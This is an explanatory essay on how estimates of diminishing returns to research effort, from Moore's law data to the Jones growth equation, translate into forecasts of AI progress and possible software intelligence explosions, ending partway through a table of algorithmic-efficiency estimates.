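# How judgments about diminishing returns to research effort shape forecasts of AI capability

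## What it means for research effort to bring diminishing returns

Forecasts of AI capability are estimates of when AI systems will be able to do a particular task, such as finishing a month-long software project alone or carrying out the research that improves AI itself. AI gets better partly because developers use more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. Finding those methods takes time, money and computing power, so forecasters have to judge how much improvement more research will bring. If each improvement takes about as much effort as the last, growing research effort brings ever faster progress, but if each takes far more, the same growth may only just keep progress going.

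Economists say an input has diminishing returns when each extra unit adds less than the one before. Economists and management writers studied diminishing returns in computer chips, crops and whole economies well before anyone applied the idea to AI, and AI forecasters have adopted most of their concepts.

### The effectiveness curve

An effectiveness curve plots a technology's performance against the total research effort put into it so far. In AI, research effort means everything that goes into improving methods: researchers' work, computing power for experiments and, increasingly, the work of AI systems. The curve's steepness at any point shows how much a little more research would improve performance at that stage.

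The best-known claim about the shape of returns to research effort comes from Foster (1986), whose book for managers, *Innovation*, describes an S-shaped curve. Performance rises slowly while researchers are learning the basics, quickly once they know what works, and slowly again as the approach nears its limits. A firm whose approach is near its limits can spend heavily on research and gain little, while a rival improves quickly with a new one. Consultants still use the model, and SKMurphy's *Chalk Talk* (2022) presents it as a guide to where a company should spend its research money.

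In a 2005 study of 14 technologies, the marketing scholars Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis found that performance typically improved in sudden jumps between long flat stretches, rather than along a single S-curve. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) tested several forecasting methods, including three standard S-curves, on 25 technologies in six markets. Its Step And Wait model, which treats progress as jumps of varying size separated by waits of varying length, predicted better than the traditional methods. The data showed some sign of ageing, since technologies that had already made many jumps tended to make smaller ones, though at shorter intervals. Until the next jump comes, a forecaster can't tell whether a flat stretch is the top of an S-curve or only a wait.

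These tests also used a different horizontal axis from Foster's, since Sood and colleagues plotted performance against time rather than effort. A technology's performance can stop improving over time because further research no longer helps or because researchers have moved to other work. A plot against time can also hide diminishing returns. If effort grows fast enough, performance may rise steadily from year to year even though each improvement takes more effort than the last.

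### Three things called diminishing returns

In discussions of AI the phrase covers three different claims, and it is easy to slide between them.

One is about training compute, the computing power that developers use to produce a model. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, so lower is better. If the training method stays the same, each tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by less than the one before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each increase removes a tenth of the loss. A loss of 3.00 then falls to 2.70, 2.43 and about 2.19, so the gains shrink from 0.30 to 0.27 to 0.24. The developers in this example are running the same method on more machines and have done no research.

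Rising difficulty means that methods get harder to improve, so that the next doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes more research than the last one did. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so it doubles when a better method reaches the same loss with half the computing power.

Duplication also reduces returns as more people work at the same time. Two teams that pursue the same idea in the same month produce less than twice what one team would. This loss could shrink if the field became smaller or better organised, but the rising difficulty caused by past progress would remain.

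Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, gives each of the last two effects its own parameter in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021). The duplication parameter, λ (lambda), describes how strongly progress responds to having more researchers at the same time. If λ is 1, no effort is wasted, and doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers. The idea-difficulty parameter, β (beta), describes how fast proportional improvements get harder as the technology improves. If β is 0, every doubling of the technology takes the same amount of research. If it is 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before, and if it is 3, eight times as much.

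From here on, "diminishing returns" without a qualifier means rising difficulty: each further proportional improvement in methods takes more research.

### Moore's law and the price of a doubling

The standard evidence for rising difficulty comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). Its main case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The law is usually described as steady progress, and Bloom and colleagues asked how much research effort it took to keep that progress steady.

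"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) defines research productivity as a technology's yearly percentage growth divided by the effective number of researchers who produced it. For computer chips, the paper estimates that number by dividing firms' research and development (R&D) spending by the going wage for skilled workers. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35 per cent a year while the effective number of researchers rose eighteenfold, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18.

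An eighteenfold rise in research effort over 43 years is growth of about 7 per cent a year, a fifth of the rate at which chip density grew, so Jones puts β for Moore's law at about 0.2. Each doubling of density therefore took about 15 per cent more research than the one before. Over about twenty doublings, that compounds to a factor of about sixteen, close to the measured eighteen.

By the same figures, chip density doubled roughly five times for every doubling of cumulative research effort. For AI, the corresponding quantity is the returns to research, r, which is the number of doublings of algorithmic efficiency gained from each doubling of cumulative research effort. It equals λ divided by β. The chip data determine only this ratio, not λ and β separately. If so much of the work overlapped that λ was 0.5, then β must have been about 0.1, and the returns to research would still be five.

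With an r of five, raising total research by half increases chip density more than sevenfold. Drawn on ordinary axes, the effectiveness curve for Moore's law gets steeper throughout, unlike the top of Foster's S. Returns diminish only in the sense that a fixed staff could not have sustained growth of 35 per cent a year. If duplication is ignored, the curve flattens only when β is above 1.

Research effort appears to bring diminishing returns across the United States economy as a whole. Economists measure the economy's technology by total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not account for. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity, measured this way, fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s, and that the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to maintain its growth rate. Jones derives a β of roughly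 3 from the aggregate data, assuming that λ is 1. This is about fifteen times the β for computer chips, and a difference that large is a reason not to apply either value to AI without evidence from AI itself.

The paper was originally aimed at a model Paul Romer published in 1990, in which a constant number of researchers sustains constant exponential growth and doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. The model did not fit the data for the economy as a whole, where the number of researchers had multiplied while the growth rate stayed flat. Defenders of the theory answered that an expanding economy spreads its researchers over more and more products, so research effort per product, and research productivity within each product line, might still be constant. Bloom and colleagues therefore studied single technologies, and found that research effort within the chip industry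 had clearly increased while the growth rate had not.

### Why progress can hold steady while returns fall

Falling research productivity does not by itself predict slower progress. Suppose a technology's first doubling in performance takes 100 researcher-years, and each later doubling takes 50% more research than the one before. The columns on the right show how many years each doubling takes under three hiring policies.

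| Doubling | Researcher-years needed | Staff stays at 100 | Staff grows by half each time | Staff doubles each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 150 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 225 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 338 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 506 | 5.1 | 1.0 | 0.32 |

By the fifth doubling, a researcher-year produces a fifth as much progress as it did at the start, whichever staffing policy the firm follows. If the staff stays fixed, progress becomes very slow. If the staff grows by half with each doubling, the doublings come at perfectly regular intervals, and an observer who saw only their dates might conclude that the research had not become harder. Moore's law looked like this from the outside. If the staff doubles each time, progress speeds up, even though research productivity falls just as much per doubling as it does under the other two policies.

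For most technologies, the last policy can't continue for long because there are too few people to hire. AI may differ, because AI systems can do some of the research, and a better system adds to the effort that goes into the next one. Some forecasters expect self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that speeds up through AI's own contribution with no growth in human staff or computing power. They assume that the effort AI adds will grow faster than the effort each doubling requires.

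### The dispute over the measure

The most thorough critique of the finding is *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, a September 2021 essay by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues. Their main objection is to how Bloom and colleagues count ideas, which assumes that each chip idea raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, because chips gained transistors more than a million times faster with eighteen times as many researchers. The transistor counts are consistent with both assumptions, so they can't show which is right.

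The essay also notes that the paper changes its unit between fields. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted years of life saved, and life expectancy had risen by a roughly constant number of years per decade. For crops, they kept percentages, even though yields had also risen in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues point out that if the analyst picks the unit that makes past progress look constant, measured productivity depends only on the number of researchers, and any field that adds researchers will appear to have diminishing returns.

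In a reply printed with the essay, the four economists granted that ideas have no natural unit. They wrote that they chose percentages because exponential growth raised living standards, and that a field needing exponentially more research to grow linearly only strengthens their case. Guzey and colleagues accept that if the question is whether a constant number of researchers can sustain constant exponential growth, only the growth rate and the number of researchers matter, not the definition of an idea. AI forecasters are asking that narrower question, since they count progress in doublings. They cannot conclude from the Moore's law result that good ideas are running out.

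The economy-wide figures appear less reliable. American total factor productivity fell by about 2 per cent between 1973 and 1982, while the transistor count of a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Guzey and colleagues conclude that a statistic showing technological decline in those years cannot be measuring technology. This seems right, at least over periods of that length.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by separately measuring how much R&D it takes to produce a patent and how much growth follows from patents. It uses US Census Bureau records on all private-sector firms with employees. Patents per R&D dollar rose from 1977 to 2017. Within a given firm, the elasticity of patents to R&D (the percentage change in patents that goes with a one per cent change in R&D) also rose, from 0.26 to 0.48. The link between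 patents and growth did not weaken. Growth that firms' own patents do not explain did decline, and changes in regulation or market structure are possible causes. An essay in the magazine Asterisk suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, also find that a firm's extra R&D produces more output than it used to, but they add that rivals' research has improved too and makes each innovation obsolete sooner.

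How serious this objection is depends on β. Patent counts measure individual steps, whereas β concerns percentage steps. With a β of 0.2, steps of a fixed size get easier over time while percentage steps get harder, so a rise in patents per dollar would not be surprising. With a β of 3, even fixed-size steps should be getting harder, which is hard to reconcile with the patent record. Patents cover only some of the ideas that matter, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody knows whether a patent today is as large a step as one in 1977. Still, the aggregate β of 3 seems the less reliable of the two estimates. Fort and colleagues also find that the elasticity of patents with respect to R&D stays well below 1. Even at their highest estimate, a firm that doubled its R&D could expect about 40 per cent more patents. That is a diminishing return to the amount of research done at one time,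 which is more like duplication than rising difficulty.

Another objection is that research may get harder within every narrow technology while new technologies keep appearing. Nicholas Bloom made much the same point in an interview, saying that individual areas slow down and that the open question is whether enough new fields arise to make up for it. AI forecasters face a version of this problem when they choose what to plot, because the curve for one way of building models can flatten while the curve for machine learning as a whole does not.

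The objection most relevant to AI concerns how researchers are counted. In one version of their estimate, Bloom and colleagues leave out R&D unrelated to semiconductors, which reduces the eighteenfold rise to eightfold. Guzey and colleagues add hypothetical corrections. If half the remaining work served other uses of semiconductors, the rise would be fourfold. If the best people had also left for software, cutting the average researcher's output by three quarters, the rise would disappear. Adjusting for wages is supposed to correct for talent, but it may do so badly. In 1976 Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 at Hewlett-Packard, about 1.2 times the average for a male graduate. The blog Nintil notes that the result depends heavily on Intel, so part of the decline in research productivity may be specific to that company.

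Bloom and colleagues responded by asking whether anyone believes that the same number of researchers, at constant quality, worked on Moore's law in 1975 and 2005. Guzey and colleagues don't believe that either, so the direction of the finding holds. Its size is much less certain, though, and forecasters need to know the size. If research effort rose eighteenfold, the returns to research for chips are about five. If it rose eightfold, they are about seven, and if it rose fourfold, they are ten or more. All three estimates use the same undisputed transistor counts.

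## How an assumption about returns becomes a date

An r of five and an r of ten both fit the history of computer chips. Whether that difference matters to a forecast depends on the equation used to convert research effort into progress. The best-known version of that equation in the debate about AI is stated in words rather than symbols.

### Effort divided by difficulty

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how long the step from human-level machines to far more capable ones would take. A slow transition would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He proposed that the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance". *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, explains optimization power as the effort going into the problem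 and recalcitrance as how hard it is to make the system smarter.

The formula doesn't determine which of these is right, because Bostrom gave no units for its terms, but it does show which assumption the answer depends on. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) worked through two cases in which a system contributes to its own improvement in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, the two increases roughly cancel, and intelligence grows by about the same amount every year. Benthall expected a rise because a system would make the easy discoveries first and then have to search longer for each new one. Benthall thought the question was still open and that answering it would require looking closely at recalcitrance.

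Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had called the same unknown "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much better AI gets at improving AI when its own work goes into that task. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares it to k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a nuclear chain reaction leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. For AI, a k below 1 would mean that self-improvement slows to a stop. A k just above 1 would give steady exponential growth, like that of the world economy, and a k well above 1 would give an intelligence explosion.

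The comparison also shows why k alone doesn't give a date. The first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, ran at a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If they had all come out immediately, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k.

Yudkowsky also recounts asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a chart on which Moore's law continued at its usual pace even after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered that machine intelligence would keep the law going. Yudkowsky objected that chips improve because engineers work on them, so faster engineers should speed up Moore's law. The old pace would continue only if chips got harder to improve exactly as fast as the engineers got better. Anyone who extends a trend line against time makes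 a similar assumption about effort, usually without stating it.

### The Jones equation

Charles Jones published an equation in 1995 that puts the engineers in explicitly. He designed it for whole economies. Applied to AI, it reads:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency, A, is rising at a given moment, and R is the research effort at that moment. The exponent on R, λ, is the duplication parameter. With a λ of 0.6, doubling the effort raises the speed of progress by about 52 per cent. The last term describes how the efficiency already reached affects the next gain, and β is the idea-difficulty parameter. Forecasters choose the constant δ (delta) only to make the equation reproduce the present pace.

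Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, g_A:

g_A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

Rising difficulty is easier to see in this form. With a β of 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 29 per cent unless effort rises to make up for it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of gains that AI researchers have already made and cannot repeat: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

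Bostrom's formula is a special case of this equation. If λ is 1, constant recalcitrance is the same as a β of 1. Returns still diminish in the sense that each doubling takes twice as much effort as the last. In Benthall's second case, β is about 2, so each doubling takes about four times as much.

The returns to research come from asking what would keep growth steady. The growth rate stays constant only if R^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β. If effort grows at a rate g_R, then R^λ grows at λ times g_R, while A^β grows at β times g_A. Setting the two equal gives

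g_A = (λ/β) g_R = r g_R

When effort grows exponentially, the running total of effort grows at the same rate, so this is the same r as before.

Forecasters can therefore estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort, as in the earlier estimate for chips. This works only if both rates have been steady for some time. If laboratories have only recently begun to hire faster, the growth of efficiency will not have caught up yet, and the estimate will be too low.

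### Why a forecast on trend doesn't need r

Suppose two forecasters agree that algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year but disagree about how fast research effort grew. One believes it grew about fourfold a year, which makes r about 0.8, and the other believes 2.5-fold, which makes r about 1.2. Each assumes that effort will keep growing as it has and calculates when efficiency will be ten times higher than today.

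They get the same date. The time to a G-fold gain on a steady path is

t = ln G / (r g_R)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Growth of threefold a year is a continuous rate of ln 3, or about 1.10. Both forecasters chose r so that r times g_R would equal 1.10, so any mistake about past effort cancels out. The tenfold gain takes ln 10 divided by ln 3, which is 2.1 years. It would take 2.1 years with an r of 0.1 or 10 as well. Someone who extends a trend can be right about the date while having no idea what the returns to research are, as long as effort keeps to its trend.

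The judgment starts to matter when effort departs from that trend. It might fall short because money, staff or chips run out. The extreme case is that effort freezes at today's level. If today's efficiency counts as 1 and today's growth rate is g₀, the equation becomes g_A = g₀ A^(−β). The time to a given gain is then a sum over many small gains, each of which takes as long as its size divided by the speed of progress at that point. The sum comes to

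t = (G^β − 1) / (β g₀)

With λ at 0.6, an r of 0.8 means a β of 0.75, and an r of 1.2 means a β of 0.5. The tenfold gain now takes about 5.6 years for the first forecaster and 3.9 for the second. They had agreed exactly and are now 20 months apart, though neither has changed any opinion about the past. The gap grows with the size of the gain. A 1,000-fold gain takes 6.3 years on trend, but with frozen effort it takes about 215 years at an r of 0.8 and 56 at an r of 1.2.

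This formula contains β rather than r, so the split between duplication (λ) and rising difficulty (β) also matters. If λ were 1, an r of 0.8 would mean a β of 1.25, and the tenfold gain would take about 12 years instead of 5.6. A forecaster can't work out which is right from past growth rates, because they only determine the ratio of λ to β.

The two forecasters disagree less if growth in effort slows more mildly. If the growth rate of effort halves and stays there, both predict that progress will eventually settle at half its old rate. They differ only about how soon progress will slow, and the one with the higher β expects it sooner.

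### When AI supplies the effort

Effort can also rise above its trend, if AI systems begin to do the research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets out the usual way of putting this into the Jones equation. The amount of AI labour is the computing power available to run AI researchers multiplied by their efficiency. A method that halves the computing power each one needs lets the same chips run twice as many. If AI does all of the research and the stock of chips is fixed, research effort is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

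dA/dt = (constant) × A^(1+λ−β)

In terms of the growth rate, g_A = g₀ A^(λ−β). Every improvement now has two effects. It uses up one of the easier gains, which lowers growth, and it adds to the research workforce, which raises growth. If λ is larger than β, the second effect wins and progress speeds up. That is the same as r being above 1. (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. The threshold is still at 1, but other values aren't comparable with the r used here.)

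The time to a G-fold gain is

t = (G^(β−λ) − 1) / ((β−λ) g₀)

and when r is exactly 1 it is simply ln G divided by g₀. The table uses these formulas with λ at 0.6 and growth of threefold a year at the moment when AI takes over.

| r | β | Years to a 10-fold gain | Years to a 1,000-fold gain | Years to a million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 94 | about 6,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 11 | 42 |
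| 1 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.0 |

The value of r matters more the more distant the target is. The slowest row takes three times as long as the fastest to reach a tenfold gain, about 35 times as long to reach a 1,000-fold gain, and about 2,000 times as long to reach a million-fold gain. Two forecasters with very different views of r could both predict the first tenfold gain to within months and still disagree by decades about later gains.

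An error in r changes the forecast more below 1 than above it. Lowering r from 1 to 0.8 adds 4.7 years to the time needed for a 1,000-fold gain, while raising it from 1 to 1.2 shortens that time by only 1.7 years. The difference comes from how doubling times change over the roughly ten doublings in a 1,000-fold gain. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) shows that, with the computing power for experiments left out, each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before.

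At an r of 1, the multiplier is 1 and every doubling takes 7.6 months. At 0.8, the first doubling takes 8 months and the tenth takes 20. At 1.2, the first takes about 7 months and the tenth about 4. Because doubling times can't shrink below zero, a high r can save at most the 6.3 years that the ten doublings take at an r of 1, whereas a low r can add any number of years. A smaller part of this asymmetry comes from r being a ratio. With λ at 0.6, lowering r from 1 to 0.8 raises β by 0.15, while raising r from 1 to 1.2 lowers β by only 0.1.

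If a forecaster thinks r is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2, the average of the two outcomes is 7.8 years, whereas using the midpoint of r gives 6.3. If the forecaster also gives a 10 per cent chance to an r of 0.5, that adds more than nine years to the average. An average date computed this way mostly reflects how much weight the forecaster gave to the worst cases, so a median or a range is more informative.

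The table also depends on two other choices. One is λ, which sets how much the timeline changes when r is above or below the threshold of 1. If r is 0.8, raising λ from 0.3 to 1 lengthens the time needed for the 1,000-fold gain from about 8 years to about 17. If r is 1.2, the same increase shortens it from 5.3 years to 3.7, and if r is exactly 1, it makes no difference.

The other is the starting speed. The table includes no jump in the pace of progress when AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden think a large jump is likely, with a central guess of eight times the recent pace. Every entry in the table is inversely proportional to the starting growth rate, so an eightfold jump would divide them all by eight, cutting the 11 years at an r of 0.8 to 17 months. A forecast of very rapid progress therefore doesn't always depend on an r above 1. If the jump is big enough and the target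 close enough, efficiency can rise 1,000-fold in under two years even as progress slows throughout.

### What the threshold requires

An r of 1 is the threshold at which each doubling of research produces exactly one doubling of the efficiency that supplies the next round of research. It corresponds to a k of 1 in Yudkowsky's comparison. Above it, Davidson and Houlden's doubling times keep shrinking, and efficiency in the equation becomes infinite on a definite date. Under the table's assumptions, that date is 9.1 years away for an r of 1.2 and 3.0 years away for an r of 2. Forecasters who use the equation take the date as a sign that something the equation leaves out must become important before then, since they don't expect efficiency to become infinite.

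The threshold for r is 1 only if AI supplies all of the research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general condition. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three terms is above 1: r, the elasticity of research effort with respect to AI's capabilities, and the elasticity of those capabilities with respect to algorithmic efficiency. If doubling efficiency raises total research effort by only 41 per cent, because people still do much of the work, the two elasticities multiply to 0.5 and r would have to be above 2.

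Tadepalli examines why the response might be weak. If research consists of many tasks that all have to get done, then even with a huge supply of AI labour on some of them, progress is still limited by the people who do the rest. Lasting acceleration then requires AI both to get cheaper fast enough at the tasks it can already do, which is the condition that r describes, and to take over the remaining tasks fast enough. Rapid progress on one can't make up for slow progress on the other. In Tadepalli's model, the last human task never quite disappears, but acceleration is still possible if the human share shrinks fast enough.

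### A threshold that can move

All of these calculations hold r constant while efficiency rises 1,000-fold or more, though the equation doesn't require a constant r. An r above 1 means only that progress is accelerating at that moment, and r may have changed by the time A has doubled a few times.

Davidson and Houlden build one such change into their model. They assume that software efficiency has a limit, and they lower r by a fixed amount at each doubling so that it reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 and acceleration ends after a sixth of the doublings. With a limit of ten billion times the starting efficiency, that is a gain of only about 46-fold. If r starts at 2, acceleration lasts for half of the doublings, up to a gain of 100,000-fold. Progress can stay very fast for a long time after acceleration ends, but the total gain depends on how far away the limit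 is. They put that distance at 6 to 16 factors of ten, a range they say involves a fair amount of guesswork.

A limit on one part of the work can have the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at improving some components of AI systems than others, leading to "growth spurts". Suppose the cost of training a model splits evenly between two processes and AI can improve only one of them. Progress on that one may accelerate for a while, but even eliminating its cost would only halve the total. Some components are also close to a natural ceiling. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast.

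The parameter λ may not stay fixed either. With a constant λ, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same percentage whether there are a hundred of them or a hundred million. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of extra engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to try one change before they know which to try next. AI experiments also have steps that must be done in order, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work.

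Trammell therefore adds to the model the technology for dividing up research and recombining the results. If this technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the ordinary threshold holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than AI technology as a whole, there is still an explosion, but a slower one. If it improves even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate once without setting off continuing acceleration. An r above 1 therefore no longer guarantees an explosion driven by software alone, though an r below 1 still rules one out. Trammell notes that hardly anyone has studied how fast this technology improves, so the objection has not yet been quantified.

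The date also depends on how long each round takes, as Yudkowsky's reactor illustrated. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this the generation time and proves that efficiency can't reach infinity on a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the limiting case in 1985. If computers double in speed after two years, and the researchers are running on those computers, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and after four years the speed is infinite. If no round can take less than three months, because people have to build and test something, the first four doublings arrive on the same dates, but each later one takes three months, and the speed is still finite after four years.

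Growth in that example is still sixteenfold a year, so a minimum generation time is little reassurance, but it does affect how far to trust the table. In the row for an r of 2, the tenth doubling takes about a month. A full cycle of designing, training and testing a frontier system might well take longer, so the figure of 2.7 years is probably too low. The long times in the upper rows don't have this problem, because every doubling there takes at least eight months.

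These changes all slow progress, but r could also rise. In the Jones equation, better AI only adds more AI researchers. Trammell points out that each AI researcher may also become more capable, and better at judging which experiments are worth running. Cunningham and colleagues find signs that AI's contribution to research has recently grown stronger. A forecaster who finds conditions below the threshold today can conclude that acceleration isn't sustaining itself now, but can't rule out that it will later.

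### Feedback through chips and revenue

The calculation so far holds the stock of chips fixed. In practice, AI companies earn money from better AI and spend much of it on more computing power. Better AI may also help engineers design better chips. Both effects add to research effort, so they lower the r that acceleration requires.

Suppose, in the earlier calculation, that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency brings in enough revenue to buy 19 per cent more computing power (an elasticity of 0.25). AI labour is computing power multiplied by efficiency, so it now grows as A^1.25 instead of A. Growth then accelerates if 1.25r is greater than 1, which lowers the threshold for r from 1 to 0.8. At an r of 0.8, the 1,000-fold gain takes 6.3 years, compared with 11 with fixed chips. The example overstates the speed because it treats the purchase of computing power as instantaneous, when it would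 take time.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) worked out the general case in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (National Bureau of Economic Research Working Paper 35155). They treat the economy as a network of research sectors. Progress in one sector, such as software, helps research in others, such as chip design, and their progress in turn helps software. This technological loop runs alongside an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if neither is strong enough alone.

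Cunningham and colleagues apply this framework to AI and get a sum of three terms that must exceed 1. The first is the software loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. In the second, more capable AI raises output, which provides more training compute and data, and these raise capabilities again. This loop doesn't depend on algorithmic research, so it could in principle drive acceleration even if researchers found nothing new. In the third, output funds the computing power that researchers use for experiments and for running AI systems. If the software loop contributes 0.7, the other two together need to add just over 0.3. Output can mean the output of the whole economy or the revenue of a single company. When it means company revenue, Cunningham and colleagues regard the loop as already visible.

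The simulation by Davidson and colleagues suggests that the effect could be large. They calibrated it to recent trends in AI progress, then assumed that all software research was automated but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. The model reached a singularity, meaning infinite growth, within six years. Bottlenecks didn't change the outcome as long as the automation of tasks advanced fast enough. The six years start when AI already does all software research, so they are not a forecast counted from today.

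*Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from the research organisation Forethought, gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself. They are about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for better chip technology and 80 per cent for producing more chips. These are judgments based on qualitative reasons, and their order is more useful than the percentages. The software loop is the least likely of the three to sustain acceleration, but developers can change software without building anything, while more chips require factories, equipment and power.

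Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect the wider economic loops to work more slowly than the software loop. The threshold for r therefore depends on the length of the forecast. Over a year or two, before better AI can lead to much new hardware, r for software alone has to be above 1. Over a decade, an r of 0.8 might be enough.

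## Measuring how much AI methods have improved

The worked examples so far assumed that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Researchers have to infer this rate, because a laboratory can count the operations in a training run and test the finished model, but can't directly observe how much of the result came from better methods. Published estimates range from about 1.5 to 10 times a year. Since r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort, raising the estimate from 3 to 10 times a year roughly doubles r if the estimated growth of effort stays the same.

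### Crediting the remainder to better methods

Most estimates start from models with known training compute, release dates and test results. Researchers fit a curve showing how performance rises with training compute when the method stays the same. They attribute any remaining improvement to better methods, then calculate how much extra compute would have produced the same gain.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a version simple enough to follow by hand. They place models on a single capability scale, which combines scores on 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems), and assume that

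capability = s ln F + b

where F is training compute, s is the gain from more computing power and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate s, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama models, since the models in each generation share a training recipe. The average s was 0.168. Among the leading models of all developers, b rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better methods was therefore worth as much as multiplying computing power by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

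The result depends heavily on s. Using only the Llama 2 models gives an s of 0.20 and progress of about 4× a year, while using only the Llama 3.1 models gives 0.12 and about 20× a year. A lower s means that computing power produces less improvement, so more of the observed gain is attributed to methods. Ho and colleagues could not explain why the Llama 3.1 figure was so low.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the familiar estimate that efficiency grows threefold a year. The paper fits a curve to data from 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, measuring performance by loss on standard collections of text. The curve attributes part of a model's loss to having too few parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) and part to having too little training text. It treats better methods as equivalent to increasing both quantities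 by a fixed percentage each year. In the best fit, the computing power needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, so efficiency grows 2.7-fold a year. The 95 per cent interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to efficiency growth of roughly 6.3 to 1.8 times a year.

Over those years developers adopted better methods and larger training runs at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. The curve also rests on the assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Anson Ho, who worked on both studies, discusses this assumption in a February 2026 essay for the research institute Epoch AI. Parker Whitfill of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had argued that it could bias the estimate in either direction. Ho concedes that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower than estimated.

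Some researchers find the least training compute that reached a given score at each date, without fitting a curve. With few models, the resulting estimate can be badly wrong. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over a year, that is a 240-million-fold gain.

### What each estimate holds fixed

The two fitted curves mostly describe pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI essay also covers post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason at length. That guess is a 10-fold improvement a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. Early reasoning models reached scores on science and mathematics tests that would otherwise have taken roughly ten times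 the training compute. Developers publish too little about the computing power they use for post-training to fit a curve, so Ho's estimate is a judgment.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained old and new kinds of model side by side, instead of relying on the historical record, and measured how much computing power each needed. For small training runs, their results and some published estimates for changes they didn't test imply that efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.5 a year. The figure is 2.1 when extrapolated to the computing power of a typical notable model of 2023, which was far below that of the largest runs. Cunningham and colleagues give the figures from the same work as 1.5 and 2.5.

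The supply of AI labour depends instead on the computing power needed to run a finished model. Tadepalli uses a rate of improvement that Gundlach and others inferred from the prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They tracked how the price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell over time, and removed the part of the fall due to better hardware.

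| Estimate | What stays fixed | What it covers | Gain per year (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss on standard text | Pre-training | 2.7 (1.8–6.3) |
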